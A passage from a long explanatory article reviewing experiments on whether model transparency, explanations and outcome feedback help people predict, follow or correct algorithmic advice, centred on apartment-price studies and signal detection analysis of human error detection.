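| 55% | 52.5% |

People did significantly worse at 70 and 55 percent than with perfect highlighting. The study did not establish whether 85 percent is worse than 100. These results support Rudin's view that an unfaithful explanation misleads people, at least when it is unfaithful enough. But even with perfect highlighting, many people stayed close to chance, although 23 of the 51 got at least 16 of the 20 test curves right.

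### What a good guess leaves out

Simulation error is a useful measure because it has a right answer and doesn't depend on people's opinion of how well they understand the model, which is a poor guide. In the study by Baer and colleagues, about 40 percent of the people whose highlighting was 70 percent correct agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although the group as a whole predicted what it would say barely better than a coin toss.

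The measure shows that a person can get from the inputs to the output, but not how they do it. Baer and colleagues also asked participants to describe the pattern the AI used. Of the 23 people who predicted well with perfect highlighting, only 12 described it correctly. Nine named a wrong pattern and two named none. Some may have known the rule but been unable to put it into words, since a jagged curve is hard to describe. Still, a person can evidently predict a model well with an incomplete idea of how it works, just as someone who assumes $1,000 per square foot can predict the apartment model fairly well.

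People can predict a model's output without knowing what would change it. Rawshan and colleagues also asked their participants to alter one feature of each case so that the AI would give the opposite answer. For wine, people with the formula succeeded 43.6 percent of the time and people with the tree 26.8 percent. These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because this task could not be solved by guessing between two answers. But it was clearly hard, even for people who had just practiced predicting the same system 40 times.

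Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, tested whether people could judge which of two models was more accurate, a step beyond predicting what a model will say. Both models predicted the price of Airbnb listings in New York, but one was trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings. The 796 participants, recruited on Mechanical Turk, saw bar charts of the features that most influenced each model's predictions and had to say which model would be more accurate. The correct answer was the model trained on New York listings.

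People who saw charts of two kinds of simple linear model chose correctly 50.9 and 54.2 percent of the time, compared with 54.8 percent for people who saw charts with random numbers. The number of features shown, from 1 to 19, had no detectable effect, although having fewer features had helped people predict the apartment model. Dinu and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt that being able to simulate a model is a good stand-in for understanding it in a useful sense. Their task differs from the apartment experiments because people can't calculate a prediction from a bar chart of importance as they could from a formula, and because they had to choose between two models rather than catch one bad prediction.

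Apartment 12, the one-bedroom with three bathrooms, shows most clearly that a person can simulate the model without judging whether its price is realistic. A person in CLEAR-2 who works through the formula gets $1,516,000, which predicts the model's output almost perfectly. She doesn't need to ask whether anyone would pay that much for such an apartment. She doesn't even need to look at the number of bedrooms, because the formula doesn't use it.

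People in the black-box conditions expected the model to predict lower prices for the unusual apartments, apparently because they assumed it would take the odd layout into account. They were wrong, so their simulation error was larger. But their lower guesses were closer to what the apartments were probably worth, and each guess stayed on the screen while they made their own estimate, so it may have acted as an anchor.

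## Following the model when it is right

On the ten ordinary test apartments, most participants would have been more accurate if they had copied the model. In Experiment 1, the rounded prediction shown on the screen missed the sale price by $165,000 on average. Participants who saw that prediction before making their own estimate missed by well over $200,000.

| Average error on ordinary apartments | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 (prices divided by ten) |
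|---|---|---|
| Two-feature formula alone | $178,000 | $18,000 |
| CLEAR-2 | $233,000 | $22,000 |
| CLEAR-8 | $248,000 | $26,000 |
| BB-2 | $232,000 | $23,000 |
| BB-8 | $234,000 | $23,000 |
| No model | $331,000 | $31,000 |

The model clearly helped, but in Experiment 1 its users got only about three fifths of the improvement they would have got by copying its predictions. Their final estimates differed from those predictions by $153,000 on average, which made their average error about $72,000 larger than the model's.

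Some of the departures must have been in the right direction, because otherwise the error would have grown by the full $153,000. But an adjustment has to be well informed to help. Suppose the model's price is $100,000 too low and a user moves $150,000 away from it. She misses by $50,000 if she moves up and by $250,000 if she moves down. If she chose the direction by coin flip, her average error would be $150,000, which is worse than the model's. In general, a move in a random direction leaves an average error equal to the model's own error or the size of the move, whichever is larger. An uninformed adjustment therefore never reduces the average error, and increases it if the move is larger than the model's error.

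How the model was presented mattered much less than whether people had one. The largest gap between the four presentations was $16,000 in Experiment 1, roughly 1 percent of the average price, and $4,000 in Experiment 2, about 3 percent. The CLEAR-8 group did worst in both experiments. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues compared this group with the other three after seeing the data and found a small but statistically significant difference.

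### Two ways to compare the groups

The researchers predicted that people would follow the model more closely in CLEAR-2 than in BB-8, but they did not find this in any of the three experiments that tested it. The table gives the average deviation from the model's prediction on ordinary apartments and, for Experiment 3, the average weight of advice, where 1 means a person moved all the way to the model's figure. The last two rows give p-values, the probability of a gap at least that large if the presentations made no difference.

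| | Experiment 1: deviation | Experiment 2: deviation | Experiment 3: deviation | Experiment 3: weight of advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEAR-2 | $155,000 | $14,000 | $123,000 | 0.64 |
| CLEAR-8 | $164,000 | $16,000 | $125,000 | 0.64 |
| BB-2 | $144,000 | $14,000 | $142,000 | 0.55 |
| BB-8 | $151,000 | $14,000 | $131,000 | 0.60 |
| p, CLEAR-2 against BB-8 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| p, transparent against black box | 0.016 | 0.069 | 0.041 | 0.001 |

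The planned comparison is precise enough to rule out a large benefit. In Experiment 1, the published statistics imply that the true deviation was probably between $9,000 smaller and $18,000 larger in CLEAR-2 than in BB-8. In Experiment 3, the corresponding range for weight of advice is 0.02 lower to 0.09 higher. A modest benefit remains possible, at least in Experiment 3.

The bottom row of the table gives the main effects of transparency, which come from an appendix. They complicate the summary in the paper's abstract, which mentions only that people did not follow the clear two-feature model more closely. In Experiment 1, people who could see coefficients deviated from the model by about $12,000 more than people who could not. In Experiment 3, they deviated by about $12,500 less, and their weight of advice was 0.065 higher. For someone whose first estimate was $300,000 away from the model's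 prediction, that difference in weight would bring the final estimate about $20,000 closer to the prediction.

In Experiment 1, the planned comparison between CLEAR-2 and BB-8 missed the effect of transparency because the two models also differ in their number of features. Showing the coefficients (BB-8 to CLEAR-8) raised the average deviation by $13,000, and removing six features (CLEAR-8 to CLEAR-2) lowered it by $9,000, leaving a difference of only $4,000. The effect of the number of features could be due to chance (p = 0.14), so it is uncertain whether two real effects offset each other.

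In Experiment 3, people in BB-2 gave the model the least weight, 0.55, compared with 0.64 in CLEAR-2, but the planned comparison did not include BB-2. The model may have looked crude to them because it ignored most of the facts on the screen, but the difference between BB-2 and BB-8 is so small that it could be due to chance.

The main effects in the bottom row call for some caution because they come from four extra tests. The team's hypotheses about ordinary apartments concerned only CLEAR-2 and BB-8. A common correction for four tests requires a p-value below 0.0125, and only the weight-of-advice result meets that threshold. So the evidence that transparency made people follow the model more in Experiment 3 is stronger than the evidence that it made them follow it less in Experiment 1.

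Still, chance probably doesn't explain the whole reversal. The effects on deviation in Experiments 1 and 3 differ by about $24,500, or roughly three standard errors. In Experiment 2, which used the same procedure as Experiment 1, participants also tended to deviate more when the coefficients were visible. Showing the coefficients seems to have had different effects under the two procedures.

### What might explain the reversal

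The training in Experiment 1 gave people a fair idea of the model's accuracy, whether or not they could see the formula. In Experiment 3, people never saw how the model's predictions compared with true prices, so the coefficients were the only sign that the model was sensible.

A formula might thus reassure people who have no other reason to trust a model, while people who already know the model's track record might mostly notice the formula's oddities, such as the deduction for each extra room. This explanation would fit both results, but the apartment experiments can't confirm it because they didn't vary the track record separately from everything else.

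Another difference is that people in Experiment 1 had their own guess of the model's prediction on the screen when they gave their final estimate. If that guess had pulled their estimates toward it, people with better guesses should have stayed closer to the model, but there is no sign that they did. In CLEAR-2, the average guess was $74,000 closer to the model's prediction than in BB-2, yet the final estimates were $11,000 further from it, a difference that could be due to chance.

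Too much information on the screen does not explain the pattern by itself either. In Experiments 1 and 2, people in CLEAR-8 followed the model least, and the researchers connect this with the amount of detail people had to take in. In Experiment 3, people who saw the same eight coefficients followed the model about as closely as any other group. If the detail overwhelmed people in Experiment 1, something about the procedure in Experiment 3 prevented this. The most obvious candidate is that people no longer had to work out the model's prediction for each apartment.

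### What people said about the model

In Experiments 1 and 2, participants also rated each prediction from 1 to 5, where 1 meant they were sure the model was wrong and 5 meant they were sure it was right. In Experiment 1, the average rating was 0.25 points higher in CLEAR-2 than in BB-8. The difference was statistically significant (p < 0.001) but less than a quarter of the typical spread between people. Despite this difference in confidence, the two groups deviated from the model by about the same amount.

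In Experiment 2, the difference in ratings shrank to 0.07 of the typical spread, and the researchers could no longer distinguish it from zero. They had not predicted an effect on confidence in either experiment. Given the number of participants, the two results are compatible with each other and with a small real increase in confidence. In Experiment 1, a developer who asked users how much they trusted CLEAR-2 could have concluded that transparency was working, although people's estimates were no closer to the model's.

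In Experiment 3, another 197 participants saw the BB-8 display with the label "Human Expert" instead of "Model". The label made no measurable difference. The average deviation was $127,000 with the expert and $131,000 with the model, and the weights of advice were 0.61 and 0.60.

This was somewhat unexpected, because the decision researcher Jennifer Logg had found that people who know nothing about the quality of some advice follow it more closely when they think it comes from an algorithm. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues suspect that the label lost its influence as participants gained experience with the predictions. But participants saw no true prices during that time, so they could only learn how the predictions compared with their own estimates. They may have relied on that comparison. In 2021, Zhuoran Lu and Ming Yin found that people who get little feedback on a model's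 performance often judge it by how much it agrees with them.

### Explanations compared with a track record

In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2024), Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues varied explanations and feedback separately. They asked 1,511 people to estimate, from 0 to 100 percent, how likely couples who had met at a speed-dating event were to want a second date. Participants saw each person's age and race, the ratings the two had given each other on qualities such as attractiveness and sincerity, and a score for how similar their interests were.

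As in Experiment 3 of the apartment study, participants first gave their own answers for all twelve couples. They then went through the couples again, saw an AI's prediction for each one and could revise their answers. The first two couples were practice. The AI, which combined many decision trees, classified about 79 percent of new cases correctly and was more accurate than the participants on average.

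The researchers randomly assigned people to one of six conditions. Two conditions offered no explanation, two included a bar chart of the features that most influenced the AI's predictions overall (a global explanation), and two included a chart of the features that influenced its prediction for the couple at hand (a local explanation). In half of the conditions, participants also learned after each answer whether the couple had in fact matched (outcome feedback).

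The team ran the experiment twice, once with 800 people from Mechanical Turk and once with 711 from Prolific, another site for recruiting participants. Unlike in the apartment experiments, participants earned more for accurate answers, up to $5 on top of a base payment of $1 or $2.

The table shows how much each addition raised weight of advice, in standard deviations (a unit for the typical spread between answers). Each estimate is the midpoint of the published 95 percent confidence interval, shown in brackets.

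| Effect on weight of advice | Mechanical Turk | Prolific |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome feedback | 0.30 (0.16 to 0.44) | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.44) |
| Global explanation | 0.15 (0.01 to 0.29) | 0.09 (−0.08 to 0.26) |
| Local explanation | 0.13 (0.00 to 0.27) | 0.14 (−0.03 to 0.30) |

Ahn and colleagues conclude that explanations did not robustly increase trust, while feedback did. The conclusion about feedback is well supported, but the results for explanations look more like a small effect measured imprecisely than no effect. All four estimates for explanations are positive, and they stay positive under different rules for excluding cases in which a person's first answer was already close to the AI's. When the two experiments are combined, the effect of local explanations is statistically significant under some of these rules, and the effect of global explanations is significant under one. The combined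 estimates range from about 0.05 to 0.15 standard deviations.

This resembles the weight-of-advice result from the apartment study. In both studies, people made their own estimate before they saw the model, and those who could see partly how it worked then moved slightly further toward its prediction than those who could not. But the displays were quite different, because the bar charts only approximated a system that nobody could read.

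In the speed-dating experiments, Ahn and colleagues expected feedback and explanations to substitute for each other, but they did not find that explanations raised weight of advice more among people without feedback than among people with it. This is some evidence against the idea that a formula reassures people only when they have no track record to go by, but it is not decisive. On Mechanical Turk, for example, the data are consistent with feedback having lowered the effect of a global explanation by as much as 0.24 standard deviations, more than the whole estimated effect, or having raised it by as much as 0.16.

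### More trust, but little more accuracy

Explanations had no detectable effect on the accuracy of people's final answers in the speed-dating task. Feedback seemed to help on Mechanical Turk, where it lowered the average error by about 0.16 standard deviations, but on Prolific the improvement was only about 0.05 standard deviations and could have been due to chance.

Even the benefit on Mechanical Turk depends on how the researchers measured error. They used the absolute difference between a person's answer and the outcome, which counts as 100 percent for a match and 0 for no match. Suppose the AI gives a couple a 76 percent chance of matching, and that is the true probability. Someone who copies this answer will be off by 36 percentage points on average, compared with 24 for someone who answers 100 percent. People can therefore get a better score by exaggerating the AI's advice.

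Squared error does not have this flaw. In the same example, it averages 0.18 for the person who copies the AI and 0.24 for the person who answers 100 percent. It also determined participants' pay. Ahn and colleagues checked it as an alternative measure. With both experiments combined, the estimated effect of feedback on squared error is almost exactly zero.

Revised answers went past the AI's prediction more often when people had feedback (21 percent, compared with 8 percent without it). They also moved away from the prediction more often (7 percent, compared with 3 percent). A high average weight of advice can hide both kinds of poor use, because overshooting the prediction raises the average and moving away from it lowers the average.

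Feedback also made people react to individual mistakes. On average, they gave the AI more weight over time. But after a case in which they had followed it and would have done better with their own first answer, they gave it less weight on the next couple of cases and made larger errors on them. People without feedback, who could not know when following the AI had made their answers worse, showed no similar drop in the weight they gave it. Seeing a model's track record can therefore convince people that it is good and still lead them to reject its next good prediction, because a model that is right four times out of five is still regularly wrong.

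### What the pooled studies show

Researchers have also combined the results of many experiments that compare AI advice with and without an explanation. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) made an early attempt in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, for which they found nine suitable articles. People with explained AI advice were more accurate than people who worked alone, by 0.59 standard deviations. They were only 0.07 standard deviations more accurate than people who got the same kind of advice without an explanation, with a confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.30.

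The results varied considerably from study to study. Schemmer and colleagues estimated that in a new experiment, the true effect of adding an explanation could plausibly lie between −0.59 and 0.74. Explanations may therefore help in some tasks and do harm in others, even though the average effect is near zero.

Haag (2026) had three times as many articles to draw on in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* ("XAI" stands for explainable AI). The comparison between advice with and without explanations covered 7,706 participants, and the additional gain from explanations was still small. The gain did not differ significantly between explanations that listed important features, gave similar examples or described what would have changed the answer. Studies with a higher risk of bias, for instance from selective reporting, tended to show larger gains,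 so the average benefit in well-run studies may be smaller than the overall figure.

Both analyses cover only tasks in which people choose among fixed answers, so neither includes the apartment experiments. They also pool people's accuracy, which differs from how closely people follow good advice. Suppose an AI is right in 80 percent of cases. Without explanations, people accept 80 percent of its correct answers and override 40 percent of its wrong ones, so they are right in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 72 percent of cases. Now suppose that explanations make the AI more persuasive whether it is right or wrong, so that people accept 85 percent of its correct answers but override only 20 percent of its wrong ones. They are again right in 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 72 percent of cases. A meta-analysis of accuracy would find no effect, even though explanations had made people accept more of both the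 correct and the wrong answers.

Experiments are more informative when they count cases where the model is right separately from cases where it is wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the share of cases in which people followed correct AI advice or overrode wrong advice. The increase was 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave a single combined recommendation and 3.8 points when it gave separate advice for each type of input. The explanations did not measurably change how often people overrode wrong advice, so the improvement came mainly from following correct advice. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell correct advice from wrong advice.

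Explanations may also help people judge when to rely on a model at all. In two experiments for *Knowing (Not) to Know*, domain experts made a series of predictions and could delegate any of them to an AI. Experts who received an explanation of the AI's general logic at the start became better at judging their own ability to do the task, which led them to delegate more often and more effectively. Participants in the apartment experiments could not delegate, since they had to give their own estimate for every apartment. Deviation and weight of advice also don't measure how well people judge their own ability.

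## Noticing when the model is wrong

For the two unusual apartments, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues treated a large deviation from the model's inflated price as a sign that people had detected and corrected its mistake. They set no cutoff for deciding whether an individual had done so, and instead compared the groups' average deviations.

The size of the deviation measures noticing only indirectly. Someone can lower a price without knowing why the model got it wrong, or notice the odd layout but leave the price nearly unchanged because they have no idea how much to take off. People's ratings of how likely each prediction was to be right would be more direct evidence, but the paper reports them only for the ordinary apartments. So it is unclear whether people who left an absurd price alone missed the problem or saw it and did nothing.

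### The one-bedroom with three bathrooms

Apartment 12 allows the cleanest comparison, because all four groups saw the same prediction for it. The table gives their average estimates.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 (prices divided by ten) |
|---|---|---|
| Model's prediction | $1,500,000 | $150,000 |
| CLEAR-2 | $1,480,000 | $146,000 |
| CLEAR-8 | $1,380,000 | $136,000 |
| BB-2 | $1,360,000 | $132,000 |
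| BB-8 | $1,250,000 | $122,000 |

People who could see the model's coefficients gave higher estimates than people who could not, by about $125,000 in Experiment 1 and $14,000 in Experiment 2. People in CLEAR-2, who were best at predicting the model's output, gave estimates barely below the model's price.

None of the groups corrected the price by enough. Nobody knows what apartment 12 would have sold for, but if it was worth $816,000, the formula's price for the same apartment with one bathroom, a full correction would have lowered the price by $684,000. On average, people in BB-8 lowered it by 37 percent of that amount, and people in CLEAR-2 by 3 percent.

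Transparency reduced how far people's estimates deviated from the model's prediction in Experiment 1 (F(1, 994) = 8.81, p = 0.003) and Experiment 2 (t(594) = −4.16, p < 0.001). The researchers had predicted the Experiment 2 result in advance. Transparency had no detectable effect in Experiment 3 (t(798) = −0.19, p = 0.847), where people gave a first estimate before seeing any model.

With samples this large, even a small effect can be highly statistically significant, so its size matters too. The published statistics imply that in Experiment 1 the average deviation was $37,000 smaller with visible coefficients, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about $13,000 to $61,000. People within each group differed so much that transparency accounted for roughly 1 percent of the variance in deviation. If one person were drawn at random from the transparent groups and one from the black-box groups,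 the black-box user would have moved further from the model about 55 percent of the time, assuming that deviations roughly follow a bell curve. In Experiment 2, the average deviation was about $6,700 smaller with visible coefficients. Transparency accounted for 3 percent of the variance, and the black-box user would have moved further about 60 percent of the time.

The estimate for Experiment 3 is also a reduction, but of less than $3,000, with a confidence interval from a $29,000 reduction to a $24,000 increase. The effects of transparency in Experiments 1 and 3 differ by a little under two standard errors, which is not quite enough to establish a real difference. With Experiment 2 included, the difference is about 2.7 standard errors, so the new procedure probably did change the effect.

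The number of features may have mattered more than the researchers thought. They judged that it had no strong effect on people's ability to correct the mistakes and used only the two-feature model in Experiment 4. In Experiment 1, however, people with a two-feature model valued apartment 12 about $105,000 higher than people with an eight-feature model, a gap nearly as large as the one for transparency. In Experiment 3, where transparency made no difference, the number of features had a significant effect on deviation (p = 0.001). It explained about 1.3 percent of the variance, more than transparency did in Experiment 1. The published table does not show which model people followed more closely.

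Surprisingly, people with the two-feature model in Experiments 1 and 2 corrected its price for a one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment less than other participants did. They could all see that the model ignored the number of bedrooms, which is a good reason to distrust its price for that apartment. As in a broken-leg case, this visible omission should have prompted larger corrections.

The unusual apartments came last, so people may have been tired when they reached them. In an earlier version of the paper, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues found no sign of fatigue, because people's guesses of the model's predictions got better during the session. Besides, tiredness could explain a gap between the groups only if looking at the coefficients was more tiring.

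### Why the direction of a correction matters

The average estimates in Experiment 1 differ by $125,000, but the average deviations differ by only $37,000, because raising the price and lowering it by the same amount produce the same absolute deviation.

A little algebra separates the two kinds of movement. For each group, let D be the average amount by which people went below the model's price, counting zero for anyone who did not go below it, and let U be the average amount by which they went above it. The average absolute deviation is D + U. The average estimate lies D − U below the model's price. Compared with the black-box groups, the transparent groups had

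- a total D + U that was $37,000 smaller, and
- a difference D − U that was $125,000 smaller.

Adding the two lines and halving the result shows that D was about $81,000 smaller for people who saw the coefficients, meaning they cut the price less. Subtracting the first line from the second and halving shows that U was about $44,000 larger, meaning they also added more to a price that was already far too high. The absolute measure counts those additions as successful detection, so it understates the harm. In Experiment 2, the same calculation shows that people who saw the coefficients cut about $10,000 less and added about $4,000 more.

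This also helps explain the seemingly contradictory results for apartment 11, the one-bedroom with two bathrooms. The table shows the share of variance explained by transparency in each test, with the p-value in brackets.

| Share of variance explained by transparency | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apartment 12, deviation from the model | 0.9% (0.003) | 2.8% (< 0.001) | under 0.1% (0.84) |
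| Apartment 11, deviation from the model | 0.1% (0.24) | 0.5% (0.07) | 0.1% (0.34) |
| Apartment 11, error against the sale price | 3.1% (< 0.001) | 1.2% (0.008) | not reported |

Transparency made no clear difference to deviation for apartment 11. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues suggest that the apartment's layout may not have been unusual enough. But people in the transparent groups had larger prediction errors for this apartment in both experiments for which the paper reports that measure, and in Experiment 1 the effect was among the largest that transparency had on any unusual apartment.

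Prediction error can show differences that deviation misses because the apartment sold for $649,000, far below the model's price. If two people in BB-2, where the screen showed $1.2 million, estimate $1 million and $1.4 million, both deviate by $200,000, but the first is wrong by $351,000 and the second by $751,000. Above the sale price, error grows with the estimate, so a group that gives higher estimates has a larger error even if it is no closer to the model. The most likely explanation is that visible coefficients raised people's estimates for apartment 11 too, and that part of the increase came from people who went above the model.

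If so, apartment 11 is better evidence of harm than the paper's explanation implies. The researchers had planned to analyze prediction error, though they hadn't predicted the direction of the effect, and the result held up in Experiment 2, which used lower prices.

The null result in Experiment 3 is based only on absolute deviation, the measure that missed the effect on apartment 11 in Experiment 1. The paper plots the average estimates for the unusual apartments in Experiment 3 but does not test whether they differ between the groups, and it does not report the errors for apartment 11. People who saw coefficients may have given higher estimates in Experiment 3 too. The data that Goldstein and colleagues published could quickly show whether they did.

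### People without a model did better

The group that had no model priced apartment 11 more accurately than the groups that had one, in Experiment 1 (t(1245) = −7.99) and Experiment 2 (t(745) = −6.41). On ordinary apartments, the same group had been by far the least accurate. People with a model were still more accurate than the model itself on apartment 11, so they must have corrected part of its mistake. They also valued apartment 12 more highly than people without a model did. The researchers suspect anchoring, meaning that the model's figure raised people's estimates even when they did not accept it.

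Judging by the test statistics, having a model raised people's error on apartment 11 by nearly 0.6 standard deviations in each experiment. Showing the model's coefficients raised it by about 0.4 in Experiment 1 and 0.2 in Experiment 2. Most of the increase in error thus came from simply seeing an inflated price, and the coefficients added to it.

People are probably still better off with the model on average. In Experiment 1, it reduced the average error on ordinary apartments by about $94,000. On apartment 11, it added at most about $550,000 to the average error, because the model was off by no more than about that much and people who had it were more accurate than the model. Even if it added the full $550,000, having the model would reduce a user's average error as long as it priced fewer than about one apartment in seven as badly as apartment 11. Such apartments are probably much rarer.

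### Telling good predictions from bad ones

A person can catch more of a model's mistakes simply by overriding it more often. Judging whether a display helps therefore requires separate measures of how well people tell bad predictions from good ones and how readily they override predictions in general.

Psychologists use signal detection theory to study tasks such as hearing a faint tone in noise, where the evidence varies from one trial to the next and even a good observer makes mistakes. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose applying the theory to people who oversee AI. They argue that such oversight, which many laws and ethical guidelines require in high-risk settings, depends on detecting errors reliably. They distinguish a person's sensitivity, which is how well she can detect errors, from her response bias, which is her tendency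 to report an error given the evidence she perceives.

For example, suppose that three loan officers each review the same 200 predictions, of which 20 are bad and 180 are good.

| | Bad predictions overridden | Good predictions overridden | Sensitivity (d′) | Threshold (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 16 of 20 (80%) | 36 of 180 (20%) | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Ben | 10 of 20 (50%) | 9 of 180 (5%) | 1.6 | 0.8 |
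| Carla | 10 of 20 (50%) | 54 of 180 (30%) | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The theory assumes that each prediction gives the reviewer some feeling of wrongness. The feeling is stronger on average for bad predictions, but it varies, so the two bell curves overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centers of the two curves in standard deviations, as *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines it. At zero, the reviewer cannot tell good predictions from bad ones at all. The formulas are

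d′ = z(H) − z(F)
c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

where H is the share of bad predictions overridden, F is the share of good predictions overridden, and z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. For instance, z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.8) is 0.84. The threshold c shows how strong the feeling must be before the reviewer acts, and a higher value means more caution.

Ana catches more bad predictions than Ben, but she is hardly any better at recognizing them. She overrides a prediction as soon as it looks more like a bad one than a good one, while Ben waits until the evidence is about four times as likely to come from a bad prediction as from a good one. If Ben used Ana's threshold, his results would be almost the same as hers. Carla, by contrast, is worse than Ana at telling good predictions from bad ones. She overrides more of the good predictions and fewer of the bad ones, which a different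 threshold alone can't explain, because changing the threshold moves both shares in the same direction.

A sensitive reviewer can still do harm with the wrong threshold. Suppose that overriding a bad prediction always fixes it and overriding a good one always spoils it. Accepting every prediction would leave 20 wrong answers, whereas Ana ends up with 40 and Ben with 19. The best threshold depends on how common errors are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. If one prediction in ten is bad and both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, a reviewer should override only when the evidence is at least nine times as likely to appear with a bad prediction as with a good one, so even Ben overrides too readily.

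Overall accuracy can hide such differences. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compares AI systems that recommend an answer with systems organized around hypotheses. It warns that two designs can lead to the same accuracy and the same rate of agreement with the AI while changing how much evidence people demand. Its results suggest that expertise does not protect people from this shift. Similarly, the nearly equal errors on ordinary apartments in Experiment 1 did not reveal the difference on the unusual ones.

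### Poorer discrimination in Experiment 1

Moving away from the model's price counts as catching a bad prediction for apartment 12 and as overriding a good one for apartments with sound prices. The table shows how visible coefficients changed the average deviation from that price.

| | Ordinary apartments | Apartment 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | $12,000 more | $37,000 less |
| Experiment 2 (prices divided by ten) | about $1,000 more | $6,700 less |
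| Experiment 3 | $12,500 less | under $3,000 less |

The results of Experiment 1 resemble the contrast between Carla and Ana. People who saw the coefficients deviated more from predictions that were mostly sound, and less from one that was badly wrong, than people who did not. A general change in trust would have moved both deviations in the same direction, so the results suggest that people who saw the coefficients were worse at telling good predictions from bad ones.

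The increase on ordinary apartments is the weaker part of this evidence because it comes from an unplanned test and is not significant after a standard correction for multiple tests. But the conclusion holds without it. If transparency only made people correct apartment 12 less, and did not change their behavior on ordinary apartments, they would still be worse at telling ordinary apartments from apartment 12. The results of Experiment 2 roughly fit this pattern.

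Experiment 3 shows no such loss. On ordinary apartments, people who could see the model's coefficients stayed closer to its predictions than people who couldn't, and on apartment 12 the two groups were about equally close. If anything, people who saw the coefficients were slightly better at telling the two cases apart, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, distinguishes between whether the relevant cues are accessible and whether a person picks them up. It lists poor attention, motivation and training among the obstacles to picking them up. Every participant in the apartment experiments could see the odd layout, so a difference in discrimination must come from whether they picked up the cue or what they did with it.

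*Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* also found that a display can affect how well people detect errors. In its two online experiments, people checked information that an AI had extracted. One experiment varied what participants learned before the task, and the other varied how the information looked during it. Both changes significantly affected error detection.

### How much two apartments can show

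Signal detection theory works best with many good cases and many bad ones. Each participant in Experiments 1 to 3 saw only two bad cases, and only apartment 12 allows a full comparison of deviations, so there is too little data to calculate each person's sensitivity. Researchers could calculate it for a group by choosing a cutoff, such as $200,000 below the model's price, and counting how often people went below it on each apartment. The result would still depend on the same one or two bad cases.

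Nearly a thousand people used a model in Experiment 1, but they all looked at the same apartment 12. The statistical tests show that similar people would probably respond to that apartment in the same way, but not how they would respond to a different badly priced one. Transparency also made people less accurate on apartment 11, which is some evidence that the effect isn't limited to apartment 12. But the model overpriced both apartments for the same reason, so the two results provide little evidence about other kinds of mistakes.

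The predictions for the ordinary apartments are also not all good. The two-feature formula priced one of them, a two-bedroom with a single bathroom, at $1.33 million, a third more than it sold for. Someone who estimated well below that figure was right to do so, but the analysis counts this as a failure to follow good advice. The sale price of apartment 12 is missing, so the researchers' judgment is the only standard for what counts as wrong. Langer and colleagues describe a similar problem with unfair outputs, because people have to choose a standard of fairness before they can count those outputs as errors.

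The most serious alternative explanation is that the coefficients simply made people estimate higher. For example, two participants might both be inclined to copy the model on ordinary apartments and go $300,000 below it on apartment 12. If one of them sees the coefficients and adds $100,000 to every estimate, she deviates from the model by $100,000 on ordinary apartments instead of zero, and by $200,000 on apartment 12 instead of $300,000. This is the pattern from Experiment 1, even though she recognizes the odd apartment as well as the other participant does.

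The published averages cannot rule this out, because for the ordinary apartments they give only the size of the deviations, not their direction. The individual responses would show whether people in the transparent groups also estimated higher for those apartments. Including unusual apartments that the model underpriced would have helped here too, because people who merely estimate higher would do better on them.

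## Why visible coefficients may hide an unusual case

In Experiments 1 and 2, seeing the model's coefficients led people to correct its price for the three-bathroom apartment less. It had no detectable effect in Experiment 3, where people had priced every apartment before they saw the model. To explain both results, Goldstein and colleagues suggested that coefficients distract users from the apartment, and that when users accurately guess an inflated prediction, their guess anchors their own estimate. They designed Experiment 4 to test this.

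### Distraction and anchoring

Someone who reads the coefficients may pay less attention to the apartment itself and fail to notice that its features don't fit together. Three bathrooms are normal in a large apartment and one bedroom is normal in a small one, so the mismatch is easy to miss unless a participant compares the two numbers.

The researchers call this information overload. They mean that a crowded display affects what people notice, not that it strains working memory. A person can overlook the single bedroom without finding the task hard, for instance because she looked first at the bathrooms and the $350,000 shown for them.

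Anchoring comes from the step where participants guessed the model's prediction. Suppose Maya sees the two coefficients for apartment 12 and works out that the model will predict $1.5 million, while Leo has a black box and guesses $1.1 million. Both then see the model's actual prediction, $1.5 million. When they estimate the price themselves, Maya has $1.5 million in front of her twice, while Leo has $1.5 million and his own guess of $1.1 million. If visible numbers pull people's estimates toward them, Leo will give the lower price.

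In Experiment 3, Maya and Leo would each have seen their own first estimate instead. They would have made it before they knew about the model, so the coefficients could not have influenced it. They would also have looked at each apartment once without coefficients on the screen. The procedure removed the anchor and reduced the distraction at the same time, so Experiment 3 cannot show which of them mattered.

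### A false belief about the black box

Leo guessed low because he wrongly assumed the model would allow for the odd layout. A user who can't see the formula has to imagine how the model works, and it is natural to imagine something like a sensible buyer.

*Explanation Navigator* (2026) examines a related problem with explanations of AI systems. When an explanation doesn't cover something people want to know, they may notice that it is missing, or they may infer it from assumptions they have made up. The paper cites a growing body of research in which users inferred something that an explanation was not intended to convey.

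In the apartment experiments, the false belief that the model considers the whole layout may have helped people, but it could as easily have hurt them. Someone who believes this might see a prediction of $1.5 million and conclude that the extra bathrooms must be worth a lot. Anchoring may be one reason this didn't happen more often, since people with a black box had already committed to a lower number.

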